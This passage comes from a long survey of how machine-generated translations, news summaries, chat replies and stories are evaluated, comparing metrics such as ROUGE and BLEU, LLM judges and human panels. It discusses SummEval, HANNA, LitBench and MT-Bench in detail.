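*Hy-MT3* also compares TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 Chinese and English translations. The ten annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, against 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. This comparison is lopsided, because repeated runs of one judge show its noise but not its bias. It is more useful to compare how often each agreed with an expert standard about which of two translations was better. TransRubric agreed on 59.9% of pairs, and the annotators averaged 54.7%. Experts set that standard by revising the annotators'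 own scores, so if anything it favoured the annotators.

For its main comparison of translation systems, Tencent ran TransRubric with two other models as judges, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge, the same model in its slower reasoning mode ranked first among the translation systems, averaging 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. It ranked fourth under a second LLM judge, built on an OpenAI model. DeepSeek may be the best translator of the group, or the judge may give higher scores to translations like its own. Only human ratings of the same translations could show which explanation is right.

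## News summaries: the answer depends on which people are asked

Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that crowdworkers and professional translators rank translation systems differently. Experts and crowdworkers disagree much more about news summaries. In a widely used set of human ratings, a panel of each scored the same summaries, and the two panels' scores hardly correlate. An LLM judge can therefore agree fairly well with one panel and not at all with the other. ROUGE, the standard formula for scoring summaries, often matched even the experts' scores poorly.

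### ROUGE and false statements

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, in 2004. The train example used the single-word version, ROUGE-1, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

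Suppose the reference summary of an article is "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday". One system writes "The central bank cut interest rates on Thursday", and another writes "Policymakers increased borrowing costs on Thursday".

| | "The central bank cut …" (false) | "Policymakers increased …" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
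| ROUGE-L | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The false summary would get the same scores with "lifted" instead of "cut", because ROUGE only detects that "raised" is missing. ROUGE also doesn't use the article. Under these versions of ROUGE, a system could add a made-up sentence to its summary without lowering its score. Many researchers report a version that also measures how much of the output matches the reference, but it penalises a true extra sentence as much as a false one.

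### Two panels for the same summaries

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries came from 16 systems of 2017 to 2019, which makes 1,600 in all. Two panels rated each one from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organised whole
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
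- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest

The expert panel consisted of three people who had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowd panel consisted of five workers per summary from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to be in the United States, Britain or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks, and they earned about $12 an hour.

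Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts did a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and rechecked any of their own that were far from a colleague's. This raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, so before the second round the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did.

Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores for each summary and found almost no correlation between the two panels. One of the paper's examples is a summary that was factually correct but contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the experts distinguished the four qualities better, and tested the automatic metrics against the experts alone.

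The table shows Kendall's τ between the experts' ranking of the systems and the rankings from several metrics. A τ of 0.25 means the two rankings put about 62% of system pairs in the same order.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 (runs of three words) | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
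| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-3 cannot detect false statements, yet it did best on consistency, probably because its scores reflected copying. The metric in the last row measures only how much text a system copies from the article, without using a reference, and it did nearly as well. Most systems of the time copied heavily, and copied sentences are rarely false and likely to share long runs of words with the reference. There is therefore little reason to expect the same correlation for systems that write in their own words.

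The references were another weakness. They were made by joining bullet points from the news sites, and some included invitations to click for more football news. The experts gave the references 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article got 4.16 and 4.14.

Some developers had also trained their systems to raise ROUGE. Fast-abs-rl, for example, used ROUGE-L as a reward and scored 0.381 on it, against 0.361 for the three copied sentences. The experts gave its summaries 2.38 for coherence, one of the lowest scores in the study. One system doesn't prove that the reward caused the low score, but one would expect this result from training on a metric that hardly tracks coherence.

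### People preferred the summaries that ROUGE scored lowest

The mismatch grew when general-purpose language models began to write summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO was trained on the reference summaries of the dataset being tested. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation from some of the same datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3 was given only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences.

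For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC, three crowdworkers read the summaries and picked the best and the worst. They received no definition of quality and chose based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The percentages below can add up to more than 100 because workers could choose several summaries.

| System | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
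|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in the reverse of the voters' order. BRIO scored twice as high as GPT-3, yet the voters chose it as the worst on 56% of articles, often because its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information. Its training data helps explain this. The dataset uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest as the text to summarize, so a system can learn to state facts that aren't in the text it is given.

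The votes were collected on newer articles because GPT-3 might have seen the older test articles during training. Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE on 500 of those older articles per dataset. The use of different articles is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference by itself.

Metrics that need no reference summary did not solve the problem. On CNN articles, four of five metrics designed to check a summary's facts against the article ranked GPT-3 last, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in its summaries. Researchers had developed and tested these metrics on older systems that copied more from the articles.

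The voters often disagreed, and all three were unanimous in choosing GPT-3 as best on fewer than 30% of articles. But their combined votes clearly separated the systems, which makes the crowd ratings in SummEval even more puzzling.

### The same judge against each panel

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an LLM judge rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries and compared its scores with each panel's separately. The judge was Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Narayanan calculated each score by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them, instead of taking a single digit as its answer. If the model gives "4" and "5" a probability of one half each, the score is 4.5. This avoids most of the ties that hurt LLM judges in translation.

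The table shows Pearson correlations for the largest judge and some comparisons between people. The last two columns compare one member of a panel with the average of the others.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One expert and the others | One crowdworker and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
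| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

This judge's scores agree moderately with the experts' ratings, and on relevance the agreement nearly reaches the human ceiling. The same scores look almost random when compared with the crowd's ratings.

The low correlation with the crowd does not appear to be due to a weak judge, because stronger judges did little better. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times its size, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average predicts the crowd's scores no better than the judge does, so the judge's differences from the experts do not explain its low correlation with the crowd.

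Careless crowdworkers would be another explanation, because nobody can predict random clicking. But one crowdworker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were responding to something in common. Narayanan also calculated the reliability of each panel's average, meaning how closely it would match the average of another panel of the same kind. The Spearman–Brown formula gives this from R₁, the correlation between two single raters, and k, the number of raters:

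Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For the crowd's coherence scores, R₁ is 0.493, so the average of five raters has a reliability of 2.465 / 2.972, or 0.83. A perfect predictor of such crowdworkers' opinions would therefore correlate with this average at only √0.83, or 0.91. Researchers sometimes correct for noise in the average by dividing the measured correlation by this maximum. For the judge, this raises the correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033, so noise explains almost none of the gap.

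The crowd's four scores rise and fall together, which partly supports Fabbri and colleagues' suggestion that crowdworkers judge a summary's overall quality and let that affect all four scores. But the crowd's overall average correlates at only 0.07 with the experts' overall average, so the two panels don't agree on overall quality either. The crowdworkers weren't just rewarding long summaries, as no correlation between their scores and length was above 0.09.

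### Reliable ratings that can't rank systems

People usually collect ratings like these to find out which system writes better summaries, so Narayanan examined how much of the variation in each panel's scores depends on the system. The measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation that comes from differences between group averages:

η² = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of all scores, x̄_g is the average in group g, and n_g is the number of scores in that group. Scores can be grouped by system or by article. Suppose two raters score two systems on two articles.

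| Summary | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, article X | 4 | 4 |
| System 1, article Y | 4 | 2 |
| System 2, article X | 2 | 4 |
| System 2, article Y | 2 | 2 |

Rater A gives the first system an average of 4 and the second an average of 2. Each system's average is one point from the overall average of 3, and so is every score, so η² by system is 4/4 = 1. Both articles average 3, so η² by article is 0. Rater B gives summaries of article X a 4 and summaries of article Y a 2, whichever system wrote them, so η² is 0 by system and 1 by article. The correlation between the two raters' scores is zero.

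If rater B and everyone like B gave the same scores every time, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but useless for comparing the systems, because both systems average 3. Agreement within a panel is evidence that its scores would come out the same again (reliability), but not that they measure what the researcher wants to know (validity).

With real data, η² is above zero even when the groups make no difference, because random scores don't average out perfectly. If 1,600 summaries are grouped by 16 systems, chance alone gives an η² of about 15/1,599, or 0.009. If they are grouped by 100 articles, it gives 99/1,599, or 0.062.

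| Scores from | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Largest judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Chance alone | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The experts' scores clearly depend on which system wrote the summary, while the crowd's scores don't for any of the four qualities. The crowd's scores do depend somewhat on the source article. Crowdworkers may have given higher scores when the story was interesting or easy to follow, but the data can't confirm that.

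A high η² by system doesn't show that a judge is right. The largest judge separates the systems more sharply than the experts do, perhaps because its scores are less noisy, but a judge that gave one system an undeserved bonus would also have a high η². Length could cause such a bonus, since this judge's scores track it. But when Narayanan removed the effect of length, the judge's average η² fell only from 0.395 to 0.369.

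The source article also explains less of the variation in the crowd's scores than it first appears to. It accounts for 11% to 16%, and some of that is chance, while a reliability of 0.83 implies that about 83% of the variation is shared among crowdworkers. Roughly two-thirds of the variation therefore comes from differences between summaries of the same article that crowdworkers agreed on, but that were unrelated to the system, the length or the experts' idea of quality. It is hard to think what those differences could be.

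A record-keeping error would produce the same pattern. If crowd scores had been matched to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still follow the article, but the scores would correlate with little else. Narayanan checked the data file by recalculating agreement within each panel, which would not reveal such a mix-up. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found a low but nonzero alpha of 0.25 between experts and crowdworkers on relevance across 1,700 SummEval summaries, which is some evidence against a mix-up. The error is only a possibility, but someone could test for it by having new crowdworkers rate a few hundred of the summaries.

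### How far the result extends

Narayanan tested one dataset, one family of models and one prompt for each quality. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared two other judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with the same ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike a correlation, falls when one rater is stricter than another.

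| Quality | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

On three of the four qualities, both judges were again much closer to the experts than the crowd was. The gap is therefore probably not specific to Qwen2.5, but this result does not independently check the human ratings.

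On fluency, by contrast, the model judges were too strict. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of summaries, while Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time. The summaries are all in lower case, which may have lowered the models' scores because their instructions were to penalise formatting problems. The models' rankings still correlated modestly with the experts' scores, with a Kendall's τ of 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. Haldar and colleagues could also predict the experts' fluency scores much better from the models' internal activity than from the scores the models gave, so that activity apparently contained useful information about fluency even though the models' scores were too low.

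The two panels also worked under different conditions, so expertise may not explain the gap between them. The experts saw one another's scores and revised their own, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Crowdworkers did tell systems apart in the study by Goyal and colleagues, where they compared three summaries side by side and chose the one they liked, although those systems also differed more in style. A new study would be needed to separate the effects of training, procedure and task, for example one in which experts and crowdworkers rate the same summaries under both procedures.

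### What older claims of agreement mean

Many papers have used SummEval to show that an evaluator agrees with people. *G-Eval* (Liu, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.514 "with human" for a GPT-4 judge on summaries, but its abstract doesn't identify the human raters. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reported record correlations with SummEval's "human judgments" on most qualities. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) described the dataset as having three expert ratings per summary and did not mention the crowdworkers.

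Correlations of this size were almost certainly measured against the expert panel's scores, since even the experts' scores barely correlate with the crowd's. The claims can still be correct, but they describe agreement with three people who had studied summarisation and discussed their disagreements, and don't show that ordinary readers would agree with the judge.

The low correlation with the crowd also doesn't show that LLM judges are bad at rating summaries. The expert ratings are plainly more useful for choosing between systems, since these crowd ratings don't distinguish the systems at all. But the experts aren't necessarily right about what makes a good summary. A news site might care more about what its readers prefer, which neither panel measured. LLM judges also aren't always closer to experts than to crowds. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite for graded scores across their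 collection of datasets.

Researchers can rarely check whether other benchmarks have the same problem. Narayanan found that only one of 13 resources for validating judges, SummEval, allowed a comparison of two panels' ratings on single outputs. Most of the others either lacked two identifiable panels that rated the same items or published only merged ratings.

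## Conversation and stories: tasks with no single right answer

A chat reply or short story has far more freedom than a translation or summary, which must stay faithful to its source, so two good replies or stories may have hardly a word in common. Formulas that compare texts agree poorly with people on both tasks. LLM judges do better at ranking story-writing systems but are still weak at judging single stories, although training on readers' or writers' choices helps. Disagreement among people explains part of the gap for stories, but almost none of it in the best-known study of chat replies.

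### Three good replies that score nothing

Suppose someone writes, "My sister is visiting on Saturday. What should we do?" The reference reply is "You could take her to the market by the river." Here are the scores for three sensible replies and a silly one.

| Reply | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Does she like museums?" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Cook something together and stay in." | 0.00 | 0.00 |
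| "Hire bikes and ride along the coast." | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "You could take her to the dentist by the river." | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The reply about bikes scores 0.10 only because it shares the word "the" with the reference. Using the museum and cooking replies as extra references would add only a match on "and". Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't help much either, because a question about museums doesn't mean the same thing as a suggestion to hire bikes. A metric that recognises paraphrases solves much of the problem in translation, but these replies aren't paraphrases of one another.

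### Chat replies on Twitter and Ubuntu

Developers of early chatbots nevertheless borrowed BLEU and ROUGE from translation and summarisation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested these metrics on casual Twitter conversations and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems. They took 20 conversations from each source and collected five replies to each conversation: one that a person wrote for the study, one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from chatbots. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest.

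The table shows Spearman correlations with the average human rating. The last row compares two random halves of the panel.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU with runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| METEOR (word overlap, including synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of average word meanings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
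| Half of the panel against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and no metric reached that on Ubuntu. Even the Twitter correlations depended partly on punctuation and very common words. When Liu and colleagues removed these, the correlation for two-word BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Four-word BLEU was almost exactly zero for all but four of the replies. It correlated with human ratings only because the version they used adds a small constant to avoid zeros, which lets matches on one and two words affect the score.

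The metrics that compared word meanings also showed statistically significant differences between chatbots on both datasets. On Ubuntu, though, their scores had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies, so a developer could easily have misread those differences as evidence of progress.

### Rating stories and ranking the systems that write them

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, the standard test for stories. It uses 96 premises from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others write the stories. Each premise has one human story and one from each of ten systems, for 1,056 in all. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the premise, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. They had to name the first character mentioned to show that they had read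 the story.

Chhun and colleagues then tried 72 automatic metrics, leaving out the human-written stories. On single stories, the best metric for each criterion had a Pearson correlation with the human ratings that ranged from 0.33 (empathy and surprise) to 0.59 (complexity). The best metric for coherence measured how often three-word sequences were repeated. Repetition was a common fault of language models at the time, so this metric may be a poor measure of coherence in stories from current models.

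At system level, the best correlations were between 0.80 and 0.96. But there were only ten systems, and they differed widely in quality, with average ratings from 1.86 to 2.73. When Chhun and colleagues removed a few of the weakest systems, correlations fell on most criteria, much as they do in translation.

LLM judges also agreed with humans more closely when ranking systems than when rating single stories. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, had four models rate the HANNA stories. The best, the open model StableBeluga-13B, had a Kendall's τ of 0.25 with human ratings of single stories, while none of the older metrics in the comparison exceeded 0.18. For ranking systems, its τ was 0.70, close to the 0.73 of an individual human rater, whose own scores are part of the average used as the standard.

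The judge was also very consistent. Averages of three of its ratings had a reliability of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 for the three crowdworkers. As with the crowd ratings of news summaries, this shows only that repeating the ratings would give similar scores. The judges agreed less with people when given the detailed guidelines that the crowdworkers had used.

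### Creativity tests marked by expert writers

Crowdworkers may not be the best judges of fiction, so Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) used professionals instead in *Art or Artifice?*. Eight writers and teachers of writing helped develop 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, such as whether the ending works and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten other experts, including creative writing professors and literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from the *New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another 12 of about the same length, working from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. Three experts judged each story without knowing who wrote it.

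| Story written by | Tests passed, according to experts | Agreement with experts as a judge (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors | 84.7% | – |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the three models applied the tests to all 48 stories and Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their answers with those of the majority of the experts. The models evidently couldn't tell the *New Yorker* stories from the others, because the experts passed the *New Yorker* stories about four times as often, and a judge that made only that distinction would have had a clearly positive kappa.

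The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41. They agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts. Much of that agreement probably comes from the wide gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest, so experts might agree less about stories of similar quality.

### Creativity scores in 2026

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) repeated the comparison with stories from newer models. They used 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 20 stories each from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. In an online survey, 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on overall creativity and ten other qualities, such as novelty, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail).

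Seven common metrics had almost no relation to these ratings, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't appear on the web, correlated at 0.07 with the creativity ratings. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds each word, had weak negative correlations with nearly every quality, so readers tended to rate more predictable stories slightly higher. The highest correlation was 0.29, between elaboration and a measure of repetitive sentence structure.

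Tutone and colleagues also used an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, an open model older than the ones that wrote the AI stories. For the human stories, Kendall's τ between the judge's scores and the readers' was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of any quality. For the AI stories, the correlation often couldn't be calculated, because the judge gave every story 5 out of 5 for creativity and five other qualities.

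Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, but the readers also rated them higher on ten, mostly by margins that could be due to chance.

| Quality | AI stories' lead, readers | AI stories' lead, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
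| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |

The judge favored AI stories over human ones by a wider margin than the readers did on nine of the 11 qualities, so some bias is likely. On overall creativity, the two margins were almost the same. Only the judge's was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied. Its scores for the human stories already averaged 4.90, which left little room for a wider margin.

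Many of the survey's readers may have rated a machine translation, since 91% were native Italian speakers and each story was available in both English and machine-translated Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories and could have removed some of the writers' style.

A bias towards AI stories could come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which might give the model both a predictable style and a preference for that style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by comparing models at different stages of training. The later stages made the models' stories more predictable but barely changed how much the models favoured predictable stories when judging.

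### Judges trained on people's choices

An ordinary LLM judge has to guess what readers like from a short instruction. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judges on 43,827 pairs of WritingPrompts stories, using Reddit votes to decide which story in each pair was better. Some of these judges were reward models. If r is the score that such a model gives a story, the probability that readers prefer story A to story B is

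P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and the probability that a reader chooses A is 0.75. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probabilities it assigns to readers' actual choices.

Votes also depend on things other than quality. An older story has had more time to collect them, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the newer story had more votes, and balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. These precautions mattered. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to age levelled off at 65% accuracy. With 1.03 million pairs that met the age rule but weren't balanced for length, it levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story.

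On 2,480 pairs of newer stories kept for testing, the most accurate trained judges chose the readers' favourite 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it 73% of the time, and small open models 58% to 60%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The advantage shrank on AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 premises, then asked crowdworkers to compare the stories that a trained judge ranked highest and lowest. The crowdworkers preferred the higher-ranked story 57% of the time and the lower-ranked one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Telling the best of 64 stories from the worst ought to be easier than choosing between two popular Reddit stories, so the trained judge had probably learned some things specific to Reddit.

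Professional editing is another source of training data. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models to prefer expert writers' edits of AI-written paragraphs to the originals. With 1,000 edited paragraphs for training, the best model reached 74% accuracy on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, four of which were unrelated to its training data. LLMs without this training, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored close to 50% and did worst when one text was by a person and the other by AI. In a new test, nine experienced writers agreed with the trained model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its two scores were more than a point apart.

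Training on general preferences isn't enough to make a model a reliable judge of writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tested judges on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, from poems to advertisements, after screening out those with factual or serious grammatical errors. On average, four standard reward models picked the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, and 14 LLM judges did so 53.9% of the time. The 81.8% reported in the abstract for reward models that reason before choosing is one model's result in English. The same model got 73.3% in Chinese, and the three models of this kind averaged about 65% over both languages.

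Other numbers in *Beyond Correctness* may also be unreliable. Two different reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The largest swing between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%, includes results on Chinese poetry that match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, which would be a very small sample. The pairs were supposed to be similar in length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so it may have been possible to guess some answers from length.

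Developers have since begun to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests its judge on 500 pairs of stories for which screenwriters explained their preferences, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques in training.

### Do machines miss quality, or do people disagree?

Low agreement between an evaluator and readers could mean that the evaluator misses what readers respond to, or that readers differ so much that nothing could predict their ratings. Knowing how much readers agree with each other helps to separate these explanations.

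In Liu and colleagues' study of chat replies, the metrics correlated poorly with human ratings, clearly because the metrics were weak rather than because the raters disagreed. Ratings from the two halves of the panel correlated at about 0.95, so a perfect evaluator could have reached about 0.99 against the whole panel, but the best metric reached 0.36. The panel's ratings were consistent partly because averaging 23 people removed most of the noise (two individual volunteers would have correlated at only about 0.6), and partly because the replies ranged from random to human-written. By contrast, annotators hardly agreed at all on Topical Chat, one of Bavaresco and colleagues' dialogue datasets.

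Human disagreement matters much more for HANNA. As with the summaries, the highest correlation we can expect is the square root of the average rating's reliability.

| Criterion | Reliability of three raters' average | Highest expected correlation | Best of 72 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
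| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

On coherence, the best metric falls 0.62 short of a perfect correlation with human ratings, but noise in the ratings accounts for 0.46 of that, which no evaluator could recover. Noise accounts for more than half of the shortfall on every criterion. These estimates are rough and make the metrics look better than they are, because Chhun and colleagues picked the best of 72 using the same stories. For a typical metric, the metric's own errors account for a larger share of the shortfall.

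The Creativity Index's correlation with human ratings, however, is still very low after correcting for noise in those ratings. Tutone and colleagues had an average of only 2.21 ratings per story. If their readers agreed about as well as HANNA's crowdworkers, a perfect evaluator would have reached a correlation of about 0.57. Dividing the index's correlation of 0.07 by 0.57 gives 0.12.

The 2023 creativity tests also suggest that the gap comes from the model judges, because the experts agreed with one another far better than the models agreed with them. In *Beyond Correctness*, the labels can't fully explain why some judges scored near 50%, because another model predicted 81.8% of the English labels. *LitBench*'s judge matched 57% of individual votes on AI stories. That result is harder to interpret, because if readers were almost evenly split on most pairs, no judge could have done much better.

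Averaging scores from 20 raters instead of three would raise the reliability of HANNA's surprise ratings from 0.28 to about 0.72, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. But some of the disagreement between raters may be taste rather than noise, which averaging hides. If one reader always prefers a twist and another always prefers a quiet ending, their average score reflects neither reader's preference. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement is taste by having the same people rate the same stories again some weeks later. If readers repeated their own ratings but still disagreed with one another, researchers would have to decide whose taste an evaluator should predict.

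## Chatbot answers: language models as judges of human preference

Like story prompts, most requests to a chatbot, such as for a travel plan or an explanation, have many good answers. Developers often compare chatbots by having an LLM judge choose between their answers. The practice spread after a 2023 study in which GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. That figure excludes ties, which made up over a third of the comparisons. The order of the answers, their length, their formatting and which model wrote them can sway LLM judges. Some of these sway people too, so a judge can agree closely with people and still pick the worse answer.

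### What the 80% figure counts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, introduced MT-Bench and reported the first month of Chatbot Arena votes. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions.

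GPT-4, as the judge, received the question, the two answers and an instruction to consider the answers' "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It was also told not to let their order or length influence its decision. It wrote a short explanation, then chose one answer or declared a tie. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

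The table shows agreement on single votes, using the first question of each MT-Bench conversation.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties excluded | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter, Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
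| Claude v1 and a voter, Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Random choices would agree with human judges a third of the time with ties and half the time without them. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's agreement with human judges on MT-Bench is about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without them.

Excluding ties also makes weak judges look better. GPT-3.5 trails GPT-4 by ten points with ties and by only four without them, because many of GPT-3.5's verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed, and excluding ties drops those cases.

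GPT-4's slightly higher agreement doesn't mean it judged better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people. On MT-Bench, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individuals 81% of the time with ties included and 90% with ties excluded. GPT-4 was much closer to this maximum when ties were excluded.

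Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six chatbots on MT-Bench included LLaMA-13B, a language model not trained as an assistant, whose answers were easy to reject. This may partly explain why Han and Kim found much lower agreement between newer judges and single Arena votes.

### Order of presentation

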